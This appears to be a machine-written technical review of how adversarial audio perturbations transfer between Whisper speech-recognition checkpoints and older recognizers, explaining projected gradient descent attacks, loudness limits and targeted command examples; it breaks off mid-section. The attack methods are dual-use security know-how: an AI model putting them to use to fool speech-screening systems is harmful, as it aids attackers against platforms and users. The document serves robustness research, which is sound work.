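# Transfer of adversarial audio between Whisper model sizes, versions and fine-tuned derivatives

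## Whisper checkpoints, what they share, and how transfer is measured

Whisper is a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI first released in September 2022 and has extended several times since. OpenAI publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, so anyone can run the models, and many organisations train them further on their own recordings. Attackers can also use the weights to calculate an adversarial perturbation for a model, which is a small change to a recording, often barely audible, that makes the model get the words wrong.

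Attackers often want to fool a model other than the one they have. A platform that screens uploaded speech, for example, may run a larger Whisper model than the attacker's copy, a later release, or a private version with unreleased weights. Transfer is the success of a perturbation on a model that the attacker did not use to compute it. How much transfer to expect depends on what the two models have in common, which varies considerably between pairs of Whisper models.

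### From sound to text

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) used an existing architecture, the encoder-decoder Transformer, for Whisper because they wanted to study the effect of a very large training set, not a new architecture. Whisper processes audio in 30-second pieces at 16,000 samples per second. It converts each piece into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid that records the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of audio produces 3,000 columns.

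The encoder passes this grid through two small convolution layers, which halve its length to 1,500 positions. A stack of Transformer layers then turns each position into a vector that describes the sound there, taking the surrounding sound into account. The decoder uses these vectors to write the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written.

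Whisper's vocabulary includes special tokens that don't stand for any sound. A multilingual model starts from a marker that opens the transcript, followed by a token for one of 99 languages and a token for the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. Other tokens switch off timestamps, mark a segment as containing no speech, or end the output. The English-only models start from the opening marker alone (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Muting Whisper*). Special tokens give an attacker some unusually short targets. The transcript is empty if the end token comes first, and the rest of it tends to be wrong if the language token is wrong.

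Every step in Whisper from the waveform to the token probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute, for each audio sample, whether raising or lowering its value makes the correct transcript less likely. The decoder also predicts each token from the ones it has already produced, so an early error can spoil the whole transcript. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper under attack falls into repetition loops or produces fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one case, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching.

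### The family tree

A checkpoint is one released set of trained weights, such as Whisper small or Whisper large-v3. The original series has five sizes, which OpenAI trained separately, with the same method, on audio and transcripts from the web. Whisper small and Whisper medium therefore share training data and method but no weights. They could not share weights directly, because the internal vectors have 768 entries in small and 1,024 in medium.

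The four smaller sizes also have English-only versions, marked by ".en" in the name. Whisper small and Whisper small.en have the same layer count and width, and their English training audio overlaps. Their vocabularies differ because OpenAI refitted the multilingual one to avoid splitting text in other languages into too many small pieces.

| Checkpoint | Released | Parameters (millions) | Encoder / decoder layers | Weights inherited from | Training audio |
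|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en, medium.en | 2022 | 39, 74, 244, 769 | 4/4, 6/6, 12/12, 24/24 | none | 438,000 hours of English |
| tiny, base, small, medium, large | 2022 | 39, 74, 244, 769, 1,550 | as above; large 32/32 | none | 680,000 hours, multilingual |
| large-v2 | 2022 | 1,550 | 32/32 | none reported | as large, for 2.5 times as many passes |
| large-v3 | 2023 | 1,550 | 32/32 | none reported | 1 million hours with weak labels, 4 million with transcripts by large-v2 |
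| large-v3-turbo | 2024 | 809 | 32/4 | large-v3 | large-v3's transcription data |
| distil-medium.en | 2023 | 394 | 24/2 | medium.en | public speech with transcripts by large-v2 |
| distil-large-v2 | 2023 | 756 | 32/2 | large-v2 | public speech with transcripts by large-v2 |
| fine-tuned derivative | any time | as its base model | as its base model | its base model | the developer's own recordings |

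The dates of OpenAI's releases come from Mintlify's documentation copy of OpenAI's *model card*. Large-v2 came out three months after the original series. Radford and colleagues describe it as an additional model rather than a continuation of the first large one, so it is best treated as a separate model with the same architecture.

According to the model card for OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*, its predecessor, large-v2, generated the transcripts for four fifths of its training audio. Large-v3 may therefore have learned some of large-v2's behavior without inheriting any of its weights. Large-v3 also uses a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, while the older models use 80. An attacker can still try the same file on both models, because a perturbation changes the waveform and each model computes its own spectrogram from it. However, the two front ends may weight the perturbation differently.

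Only models lower in the table inherit weights from another model. Turbo is a pruned and fine-tuned large-v3, according to the card for OpenAI's *whisper large v3 turbo*. OpenAI trained it for two more passes over transcription data, according to the release note quoted in *Whisper large-v3-turbo* (2024). It was not distilled, meaning trained as a small model to imitate a large one, though it is sometimes described that way. Distil-Whisper was distilled. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) copied the teacher's entire encoder and froze it, so any recording, perturbed or clean, produces the same encoder output in large-v2 and distil-large-v2.

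Fine-tuned derivatives are the most common case of inheritance in practice. Each starts as an exact copy of a base model, the public pretrained checkpoint, and further training on other data changes its weights. OpenAI's model card for large-v3 refers to a guide for fine-tuning with as little as five hours of labelled speech.

### Kinds of attack, and two measures

The attacker computes the perturbation on the source model and then tries the finished audio on the target model. If the two are the same model and the attacker uses its weights and gradients, the attack is white-box. Transfer is about the cases where the source and target differ.

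Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack only has to cause errors, and the output can be gibberish. A targeted attack has to produce a chosen output, such as a particular sentence, called the target transcript. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, used the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and required Whisper to transcribe it exactly. Emptying the transcript is also a targeted goal, but a much simpler one because the attack only has to force a single token.

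An input-specific perturbation suits one recording, and the attacker has to repeat the computation for the next. A universal perturbation is a single sound meant to work on any recording. The attacker computes it on a training set of recordings and tests it on others. Some universal perturbations lie on top of the speech; Raina and colleagues instead put theirs in front of it, as a segment of 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples) with its amplitude capped at 0.02. They report how often the transcript comes out empty and how many words remain on average. Most other experiments report the word error rate (WER):

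WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the output, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Three substitutions and one deletion in a ten-word sentence give a WER of 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit. If the model outputs 25 unrelated words for the same sentence, the lowest possible error count is ten substitutions and 15 insertions, which gives 250%. Figures above 100% are common for Whisper under attack because of its repetition loops. Formatting differences can also inflate the rate. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and punctuation before counting errors lowered WER by up to half on some datasets, so WERs from two papers are comparable only if both cleaned the text in similar ways.

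The usual measure of loudness is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

where x is the recording, δ the perturbation, and ‖·‖₂ the square root of the summed squares of the samples. A higher value means a quieter perturbation. At 0 dB it is as powerful as the speech. At 27 dB, the limit that Nafez and colleagues set, it has about 1/500 of the speech's power, and at 40 dB, one of the levels in Olivier and Raj's tests, 1/10,000. Nafez and colleagues describe their 27 dB perturbations as a steady background hiss that listeners may faintly notice in pauses.

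### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks on Whisper build on one algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with no perturbation, δ₀ = 0, and repeats this update:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign( ∇L(f(x + δₜ), y) ), −ε, +ε )

The loss L measures how improbable the correct transcript y is under the source model f. Its gradient ∇L holds one number for each audio sample, positive if raising that sample would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each number, moves every sample by a small step α in that direction, and then clips any sample of the perturbation that exceeds the cap ε, which is the "projection" in PGD's name. After dozens or hundreds of rounds, most of the perturbation is close to the cap, in the directions that most increase the source model's loss.

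The cap ε limits the loudness of δ. If no sample of δ exceeds ε, the power of δ cannot exceed ε², so setting ε² to 1/500 of the recording's power keeps the SNR at 27 dB or above. Nafez and colleagues do this for each utterance and run 50 steps, with a momentum term that carries part of each step's direction into the next. Olivier and Raj run 200 steps, which takes about two minutes per utterance for Whisper medium on one A100 graphics processor.

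For a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the target transcript. Targeting whole sentences takes more work, so Olivier and Raj added a penalty on the size of the perturbation, tightened the cap each time the attack succeeded, and allowed 2,000 steps, which took about 25 minutes on Whisper medium. They also had to double the weight of the first token, which was harder to change than the others. The same kind of loop produces a universal perturbation when gradients from many recordings update a single δ.

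Nothing in the formula refers to the target model. Any damage there is a by-product of the damage to the source.

### Why a perturbation might carry over

A simplified version of PGD shows where the by-product comes from. With a single step of full size, the perturbation is δ = ε · sign(gₛ), where gₛ is the gradient of the source model's loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for image classifiers. It was based on the idea that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, so many tiny changes in the right directions add up.

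Suppose the target model is also roughly linear over so small a change, and call the gradient of its loss gₜ. Its loss then changes by the sum of gₜ times δ over all audio samples. Where the two gradients have the same sign, a sample contributes ε times the size of the target's gradient there. Where the signs differ, it takes that amount away. Write ‖gₜ‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient, and a for the share of this sum that lies on samples where the signs agree. The agreeing samples contribute a and the others take away 1 − a, so

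rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖gₜ‖₁ · (2a − 1)

If source and target are the same model, a is 1 and the rise is ε · ‖gₜ‖₁, the white-box gain that Nafez and colleagues derive for the same kind of cap. At a = 0.5 the pushes cancel and nothing transfers, and below 0.5 the perturbation would slightly improve the target's performance. The perturbation achieves 20% of the white-box gain at a = 0.6 and half of it at a = 0.75.

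Suppose a recording has four samples, on which the target's gradient has sizes 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the source's gradient has the same sign as the target's on the first and last samples only, then a = (5 + 1)/10 = 6/10. The rise is ε · (5 + 1 − 3 − 1) = 2ε, compared with 10ε for the white-box attack. The signs agree on only half of the samples, but a is above one half because those samples include the one to which the target is most sensitive.

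These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on Whisper, but they show why slight agreement between models can help an attacker a lot and why random noise of the same loudness helps so little. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples. If the target's sensitivity were spread evenly over them, random signs would typically leave 2a − 1 within about 0.0025 of zero.

The formula has two factors, and experiments on images support both. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared classifiers of handwritten digits and found that the better two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the perturbations computed on each model were. The same paper stresses that alignment gives only a relative measure, because the size of the target's gradients also matters. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) also found that adversarial images transferred better when the target model had larger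 gradients on them. Low error on a target model can therefore mean either that the target has little in common with the source or that it is hard to disturb by any means.

It is less certain how well this linear account applies to real attacks on speech. PGD takes many steps, and each one uses the gradient at a new point. In tests on tens of pairs of image models, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the source's and target's gradients could grow less and less alike after the first few steps, so a longer attack can end up exploiting features specific to the source. Nafez and colleagues defend the linear account for perturbations as quiet as theirs and cite earlier evidence that linear terms explain much of the vulnerability of neural networks. Even so, the formula predicts loss rather than words, and a rise in loss may leave every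 word unchanged or change one early token and make the rest of the sentence wrong. The formula is a reasonable guide to which pairs of models should transfer better than others, but it predicts the resulting WER poorly.

### What a fair measurement needs

Transfer is measured by how much the attack raises the target model's WER, so a WER of 60% means little without the clean WER on the same recordings, measured with the same decoding settings and text clean-up. On the English audiobook set LibriSpeech, Olivier and Raj measured a clean WER of 5.8% for Whisper tiny and 1.6% for large. On Arabic recordings, Nafez and colleagues measured 24.7% for a Whisper medium that they had fine-tuned on the language.

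Testing a model with random noise at the same SNR as the attack shows how much of the damage comes from loudness alone. Published controls do not always match the attack's level. Olivier and Raj used white noise at 0 dB, which gave a WER of 93.2% for Whisper tiny and 32.6% for large. The large model is therefore much more robust to noise, but this noise is 35 to 40 dB louder than most of their attacks. Nafez and colleagues mixed babble (many voices talking at once) into Polish speech at 15 dB, and the WER of a fine-tuned Whisper medium rose from 9.6% to 12.9%. Their adversarial perturbations are 12 dB quieter than the babble, so loudness alone cannot account for a large rise in WER under attack. For a prepended perturbation, the equivalent control is a random segment of the same length. Raina and colleagues tried one, and it had no effect.

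A white-box attack on the target model estimates the upper limit for a transferred attack, because it uses full access to that model. Nafez and colleagues trained one Polish version of Whisper medium specifically to resist perturbations from its base model. Its WER was 12.0% on clean speech, 24.2% under perturbations from the base model, and 57.5% under a white-box attack. The transferred attack therefore caused about 27% of the white-box attack's increase in WER. Without the white-box result, the model would look far more robust than it is. This ratio makes sizes and versions easier to compare, but Whisper's runaway insertions can distort it, so the raw WERs should be reported with it.

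Olivier and Raj tested the untargeted attack on 75 recordings and the targeted attack on only 17, so a single success in the targeted test changes the rate by about six percentage points. Nafez and colleagues tested on about four hours of speech per language but give no error bars.

To credit transfer to something that Whisper models share, an experimenter also has to test the same perturbations on an unrelated model with different weights and training data. Olivier and Raj had a suitable model, a Transformer recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit that was trained only on LibriSpeech and had a clean WER of 2.4%. Under white-box attacks it was about as fragile as Whisper small, which makes it a fair match for that size. If perturbations from Whisper base degraded both models equally, Whisper's shared training data would explain none of the transfer. If they degraded only Whisper small, shared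 training would be the likelier explanation, though the near-identical architecture of the Whisper models could also explain the transfer.

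## Transfer between older, independently trained recognizers

Before Whisper, researchers mostly tested attacks on open-source recognizers such as Mozilla's DeepSpeech and the models in Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit. Developers trained these from scratch on transcribed speech, so two of them normally shared no weights. Targeted perturbations almost never transferred from one to another, even when both had the same architecture and training data. Whisper small and Whisper medium have less in common than such a pair, so the older results are a natural baseline for them.

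### Nine copies of DeepSpeech

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test, reported in the appendix of *SoK*, their survey of attacks on voice systems. They trained nine DeepSpeech recognizers on LibriSpeech with identical settings except for the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Each reached a WER of about 8%. DeepSpeech (later papers call this version DeepSpeech2) cuts the audio into short frames, computes features for each, and passes them through a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames. The network gives every frame a probability for each character, and a search procedure assembles the characters into words.

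Abdullah and colleagues picked 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and 11 target transcripts, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They used a 2018 targeted attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. For many recordings they kept both quiet versions, for which the source model gave the target transcript a modest probability, and louder ones, for which it gave a high probability. This produced 17,243 samples that worked on the source model. None worked on any other model, and the target transcript never appeared even among the other models' ten most probable outputs.

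Abdullah and colleagues then trained another nine models that also shared the random seed. Models trained with the same seed and data should in principle be identical, but graphics processors introduce small, unpredictable differences into the calculations, and they attribute the differences between the models to this. Again, no samples transferred. None of the 239,968 samples from a second attack, PGD, transferred either. They chose PGD because it pushes samples further past the point where the source model's output changes.

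Many of the samples are snapshots of the same attack at different steps, so they are not independent. The first 17,243 cover at most 1,078 combinations of recording and target transcript. Even so, a true transfer rate of 1% would almost certainly have produced some successes. The larger limitation is that the experiment counted only exact matches to the target transcript. It did not measure how many words the other models got wrong, so the zero transfer rate applies only to targeted attacks.

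In a further test, the perturbations had some effect on the other models, but only enough for a small change of wording. Instead of an unrelated command, the target was the transcript that the source model ranked second most likely, which usually differs from the correct one by a few similar-sounding words. With this target, 6.5% of the quiet samples and 40% of the loud ones transferred. With the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3.0% and 31%. According to Abdullah and colleagues, loudness helped because it can place a sample well beyond the source model's decision boundary, so the sample can still succeed when another model's boundary is in a slightly different place.

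### Taking a recognizer apart

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of a recognizer one at a time to find out what was blocking transfer (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, 2022). They started with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a far simpler recognizer. It had about 250,000 parameters and was trained on one-second recordings of the spoken digits one to nine.

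They trained five copies with the same settings and the same seed, then attacked each copy, trying to turn every digit into each of the other eight. The attack ran for 500 steps with no cap on the perturbation's size, and they kept only samples that the source model assigned to the wrong digit with more than 99% confidence. On average, 42% of these samples transferred, meaning that another copy also output the attacker's digit. This experiment was the control. For each variation, they retrained five models and repeated the attack.

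| Part changed | Replacement | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| none (control) | – | 42% |
| input | images of handwritten digits, flattened into a single row of numbers | 19% |
| input features | trainable layers instead of a fixed formula | 60% |
| recurrent layer | a convolutional layer | 88% |
| output | one label per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| vocabulary | 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
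| length | four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

The 19% result for images reflects a poor match between images and a speech model. Flattening an image separates neighbouring pixels, and the audio pipeline then processes the row as if it were sound. Adversarial images usually transfer well, and when Abdullah and colleagues trained an ordinary image network of about the same size on handwritten digits, every sample transferred.

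The fixed formula in the third row of the table produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the spectrum. Whisper's log-mel spectrogram comes from the same calculation without its last step. The transfer rate hardly depended on the number of attack steps when the models used MFCCs, but without MFCCs it fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, a sign that the longer attacks were overfitting the source model. Abdullah and colleagues infer that MFCCs smooth the input and so help the models resist transferred perturbations.

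The recognizer's output had the largest effects on transfer. When a recognizer labels every frame, an attack can fail in many places, because a few wrong characters can turn the target word into a different one. Longer transcripts are also harder to transfer. If each of the four digits transferred independently at the control's rate of 42%, all four would succeed together in about 3% of cases (0.42⁴), close to the 4% that the experiment found. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer in about two cases in a million.

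Length cannot explain the whole gap, though. "Open the door" has only three words, and at 42% per word about 7% of the DeepSpeech samples with that target should have transferred, but none of the 2,253 did. Vocabulary size probably accounts for some of the gap, since 30 words were enough to cut the rate by more than half and LibriSpeech has hundreds of thousands. The recognizer's size and complexity may account for more of it.

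These percentages are also a limited guide to real systems. The attack had no loudness cap, so the 42% is not comparable with rates for quiet perturbations. The experiments changed one part at a time, and the gains did not carry over to larger models. When Abdullah and colleagues trained full-size recognizers without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, transfer was still 0%. Whisper's lack of recurrent layers should make transfer easier, but its long transcripts and large vocabulary should make it harder.

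### Why a precise goal transfers badly

Vocabulary and length both determine how many outputs the attacker has to rule out. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, generalized this into the hypothesis that the more precisely an attack specifies the output, the less likely it is to transfer. They proposed it while explaining why self-supervised pretraining makes targeted transfer much easier. An attack on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images, has to pick one of ten classes, whereas an attack that specifies five English words has to pick one of about 10²⁶ possible sequences.

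Their first experiment used an image attack that had to force the k most probable classes into a chosen order, whereas an attacker usually only needs a wrong class to rank first. With k = 3, the top classes for a picture of an airplane might have to be car, bird and frog, in that order. There are ten possible targets for k = 1, 720 for k = 3 and more than 3.6 million for k = 10.

Olivier and colleagues computed the perturbations on one image network, ResNet18, and tested them on a larger one, ResNet50, using 256 images and three repetitions for each k. They measured the share of the k positions that held the right class, which would be 10% with random guessing. The transferred attack scored above 30% at k = 1, but its score fell close to 10% as k grew, so almost nothing transferred at large k. The white-box score stayed above 95% throughout, which means the drop did not happen because the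 harder attacks failed on ResNet18 itself.

Attack length also changed with k because the attack ran for 1,000 steps per class. The more precise attacks were therefore longer, and overfitting may have contributed to the decline.

In the second experiment, Olivier and colleagues instead gave a speech attack an easy goal, which was to make the transcript begin with the word "But" at an SNR of 30 dB. They trained five small Conformers, recognizers that combine Transformer layers with convolutions, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, and the five differed only in their random seeds. The attack worked on the source model for 96% to 100% of the 93 recordings. On the other models it worked 18% of the time on average, and between 11% and 28% for individual pairs of source and target models.

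Olivier and colleagues compare the 18% with 0% for complete sentences, but the 0% comes from the DeepSpeech experiment in *SoK*, so the architecture and the attack differ as well as the goal. They did not try full sentences on the same five Conformers, which would have isolated the effect of precision. The image experiment is better controlled than this comparison. The near-miss transcripts on DeepSpeech add evidence from a single set of recognizers, where a modest goal also transferred when a distant one did not.

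Olivier and colleagues suggest that differences in the features that models learn limit transfer. Speech is highly redundant, and people can follow it with most of the frequencies filtered out, so two recognizers can reach the same accuracy by relying on different cues in the sound. A perturbation manipulates the cues that the source model uses. Adding one word may require changing only a few cues, and there is a fair chance that the other model uses those too. Adding a whole sentence requires changing many, and the attack fails if the other model ignores even a small part of them. Olivier and colleagues did not measure how much the cues overlap, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the steep fall in transfer from one digit to four.

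If they are right, two Whisper models could resist the same attacker's sentences and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that empties the transcript. Emptying the transcript is an even simpler goal than adding "But" and leaving the rest intact.

### Attacks that did carry over

A few targeted attacks from the same years did work on recognizers whose weights the attacker did not have. *CommanderSong* (2018) hid voice commands in music, using a Kaldi model as the source. It added random noise while computing the samples so that they would still work when played through a loudspeaker. The samples for "open the door" and "good night" worked every time on two products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on one, probably meaning that two of the three words were recognized, and 0% on the other. Every sample tried on DeepSpeech failed.

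In the loudspeaker samples for which *CommanderSong* gives an SNR, the perturbation was almost as powerful as the song (below 2 dB), though none of the listeners in a survey could make out the command. The two systems may also have been related. In *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues suggest that iFLYTEK was running a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, as it had done in the past, and that fine-tuning may leave decision boundaries mostly unchanged. If so, CommanderSong was an early case of transfer through inherited weights.

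Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, attacked commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They first tried transferring samples directly from a Kaldi model, and counted a command as successful if at least one sample carrying it worked. All ten commands succeeded on Google's model for phone calls, but none did on its model for voice commands, and only one to three did on each of the other companies' services. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the phone-call model was the exception. The Kaldi model takes audio at 8,000 samples per second, the usual rate for telephone speech, so the two models may have been trained on similar audio.

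Chen and colleagues then sent about 1,500 recordings to each service and trained a small substitute model on the answers. The attack alternated between the substitute and the Kaldi model, tested intermediate versions on the service itself, and kept those that worked. All ten commands now succeeded on every service except Amazon's, where four did, at an average SNR of 9 to 13 dB. The attack used the service's answers both to train the substitute and to select the samples, so its success reflects much more than transfer. When they trained the substitute without those answers, only one of four commands worked on Google's voice-command model.

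*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the zero result for DeepSpeech more directly. It argues that the failed samples had overfitted their source model, and that the robustness of the perturbation matters more for transfer than the similarity of the models. The test used the same kind of attack, with noise simulated during the computation and DeepSpeech 0.1.0 as the source. Of the samples for "where is my car", 140 out of 141 also worked on each of two later DeepSpeech versions. For "how is the weather", 13 out of 78 worked on one later version and 12 on the other. No sample for "turn off the light" worked on either version, but 87 out of 92 worked on a Microsoft service.

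This is real targeted transfer, so the zero result does not hold for all speech recognizers. But the SNR was only about 4 to 12 dB, which gives the perturbation roughly 6% to 40% of the original audio's power. A perturbation that loud may contain enough of the target phrase's sound for many recognizers to pick it up. That would also explain why an unrelated Microsoft system was sometimes easier to fool than the next version of DeepSpeech. The result is weak evidence about quiet perturbations, which have to rely on details of what a model has learned.

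Signal-processing attacks avoid this dependence on the model. They exploit differences between human hearing and feature extraction, which is similar in most recognizers. The survey *SoK* lists one that hid chosen commands in noise and worked on 12 voice systems. Another, from *Hear "no evil", see "kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021), caused errors in six systems while the speech still sounded clean to people. As of 2022, no attack of this type had used clean-sounding audio to produce a transcript of the attacker's choice. Because these attacks need no gradients, their success on many systems is not evidence that separately trained networks share learned weaknesses.

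Untargeted attacks should transfer best because their goal is the least precise, but neither the DeepSpeech experiment nor the study of small recognizers measured them. According to Olivier and colleagues, most earlier claims of transfer between large recognizers were about untargeted attacks. In their own pretraining experiments, perturbations that failed to produce the chosen sentence on recognizers without such pretraining still made them get most of the words wrong. An attack with a targeted success rate near zero can therefore still ruin the transcript.

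## Transfer between models with self-supervised pretraining

Attacks that make a recognizer output a chosen sentence almost never transferred between models of the DeepSpeech generation unless the perturbation was loud. That changed with models such as wav2vec 2.0 (2020) and HuBERT (2021), which learn first from unlabelled audio and then from transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper on transcribed audio from the start, so it does not belong to this group. But experiments on the group include pairs of models with the same pretrained weights, pairs with similar pretraining audio, and pairs with neither, so they help show whether shared weights or similar audio matters for transfer.

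### Pretraining without transcripts

Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both take the raw waveform as input. Convolutional layers turn it into a sequence of vectors, and Transformer layers add context from the rest of the recording. Pretraining masks some of the vectors. Wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick the correct quantized vector for each masked position from a set that includes incorrect ones. HuBERT is trained to predict a cluster label for each masked position. These labels come from clustering MFCCs at first, and later from clustering HuBERT's own features.

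Neither pretraining task requires transcripts. To make a speech recognizer, developers add an output layer and fine-tune the model on transcribed speech, usually with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Like DeepSpeech, a CTC model gives each character a probability at every frame, and it has no decoder like Whisper's.

### A chosen sentence at 30 dB

Olivier and colleagues attacked such recognizers with 85 recordings from LibriSpeech. They used two source models at once, the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and added their losses together:

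minimise L₁(x + δ, t) + L₂(x + δ, t), with the SNR held at 30 dB

Here t is the target transcript, L₁ is the loss of wav2vec 2.0 and L₂ is the loss of HuBERT. A perturbation that lowers both losses cannot depend on the quirks of only one model. A third pretrained model, Data2Vec-Base, supplied no gradients and was used only to decide when to stop, much as a validation set is used to detect overfitting in ordinary training. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps.

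At 30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the speech's power. Relative to the original audio, the perturbations that transferred between versions of DeepSpeech were roughly 60 to 400 times as powerful as a 30 dB perturbation.

| Target models | Number | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| self-supervised pretraining on related audio | 6 | 50–81% |
| self-supervised pretraining on other audio | 2 | about 20% |
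| no self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

Success here is measured by word accuracy against the target transcript, so a partly correct sentence gets partial credit, whereas the DeepSpeech experiments required an exact match. Two unrelated English sentences often share a word such as "the", which may account for part of the 6–8%, but chance matches cannot explain 50% or more. None of the twelve models was used to compute the perturbations.

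The four models without pretraining still had error rates of 63% to 91% against the correct transcripts, although hardly any of the attacker's words appeared in their output. A perturbation made on one recognizer can therefore ruin the transcript of another that isn't closely related to it. If an attack on Whisper medium raised the WER of Whisper large to 70%, that alone would be weak evidence that the two had anything special in common. It would be better evidence if the attacker's chosen words also appeared in Whisper large's transcript.

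### Same weights or only the same method

The twelve models differ in many ways at once. Olivier and colleagues therefore also ran an ablation, a set of comparisons in which they varied the pretraining and computed perturbations on one wav2vec 2.0 model at a time. (The caption of their results table describes the rows as the source models, but the table's header and the text show that the columns are.)

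The most informative source was a Base model fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed speech. Its perturbations reached a targeted success of 53% to 73% on models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with more transcribed speech, but only 3% to 8% on Large models.

The Large models also had self-supervised pretraining, but their scores were about as low as those of the four unpretrained recognizers in the main experiment. A shared pretraining method was therefore not enough for attacks from this source to transfer well. Inherited weights raised the success rate at least sixfold, even though a model fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed speech makes far more mistakes than models fine-tuned from the same weights on more speech. Fine-tuning apparently changes how well a model transcribes without removing most of what the perturbation exploits. Nafez and colleagues tested the same relation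 again in 2026 on fine-tuned versions of a multilingual wav2vec 2.0.

The comparison with unpretrained models is less reliable. Olivier and colleagues had to train their own wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch, and these were weak. One had a WER of 9.1%, compared with a published figure of 3.0%. A poorly trained recognizer may be a poor source of perturbations for reasons unrelated to pretraining. The one-hour model was also inaccurate, yet its perturbations transferred well, which partly answers this objection. But they did so only to models that shared its weights, so the result is stronger evidence for inheritance than for pretraining in general.

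### Size, audio and dropout

The Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 have the same number of Transformer layers and the same vector width as the encoders of Whisper small and Whisper medium, respectively. The 3–8% transfer rate from Base to Large therefore suggests that adversarial audio crafted to produce a chosen transcription may also transfer poorly between Whisper sizes.

The choice of source also matters, so this isn't a firm prediction. The main experiment used two Large models as sources, a long optimization and a stopping check, and it reached transfer rates of 50% or more on six other models. The ablation's one-hour model was a much weaker source. A low transfer rate from a single source is therefore only a lower limit on what a more careful attacker could achieve against the same target.

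Success also varied with the pretraining audio. The two source models in the main experiment were pretrained on audiobooks, and success was highest on models pretrained on related audio. It fell to about 20% on the two models pretrained on other audio. Two models are too few to rule out other causes, but a drop of this size would make sense if the audio determines which cues a model learns to use.

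Olivier and colleagues also identify dropout during optimization as a factor in transfer. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Developers normally use it only in training, but an attacker can leave it on while computing a perturbation. Each gradient then comes from a slightly different network, so the perturbation is less likely to overfit any one of them, much as if the attacker had used more source models. Two experiments on the same pair of checkpoints could therefore give different transfer rates if only one attacker left dropout on.

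### Do pretrained models share more features?

Olivier and colleagues explain the high success rates by proposing that transfer depends on how many features two models share. A recognizer that learns only from transcripts can rely on whichever features are enough to tell words apart, but a model that has to fill in hidden audio needs a fuller description of the sound. Two such models should therefore share more features.

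A little extra overlap could matter a lot. Suppose, hypothetically, that a target sentence requires changes to 20 cues, and the target model uses each of them independently with probability p. The chance that it uses all 20 is p²⁰, which is about 1% at p = 0.8 and 36% at p = 0.95. An untargeted attack needs only some of the cues, so it would cause errors in both cases. This matches the experiment, where pretraining made a large difference to targeted success, while untargeted errors were common even without pretraining.

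Olivier and colleagues argue for this explanation but do not measure the overlap. In their 2022 abstract, they call self-supervised pretraining the main cause of the vulnerability and say they propose an explanation. In the abstract of the 2023 workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, they call pretraining "a major cause" and no longer mention an explanation.

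*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) had already measured overlap between nine smaller models, all pretrained on LibriSpeech. The study fed the same recordings to each model and computed how strongly the resulting sets of vectors corresponded. Models with the same training objective were always more alike than models with different objectives, even when the models with different objectives had the same kind of layers. This supports the premise that the pretraining task shapes the features. But the comparison included no recognizer trained on transcripts, so it cannot show whether self-supervised models overlap more than supervised ones do.

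A more direct link between features and transfer comes from Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*. Their attack uses no transcript at all. It averages the features from all layers of a pretrained model and pushes this average, z, as far as possible from its value on the clean recording:

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂, with every sample of δ capped at ε

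They then gave the perturbed audio to a recognizer built on a frozen wav2vec 2.0. This recognizer's WER on the same 100 clean recordings was 0%. All three kinds of perturbation in the table were about equally loud.

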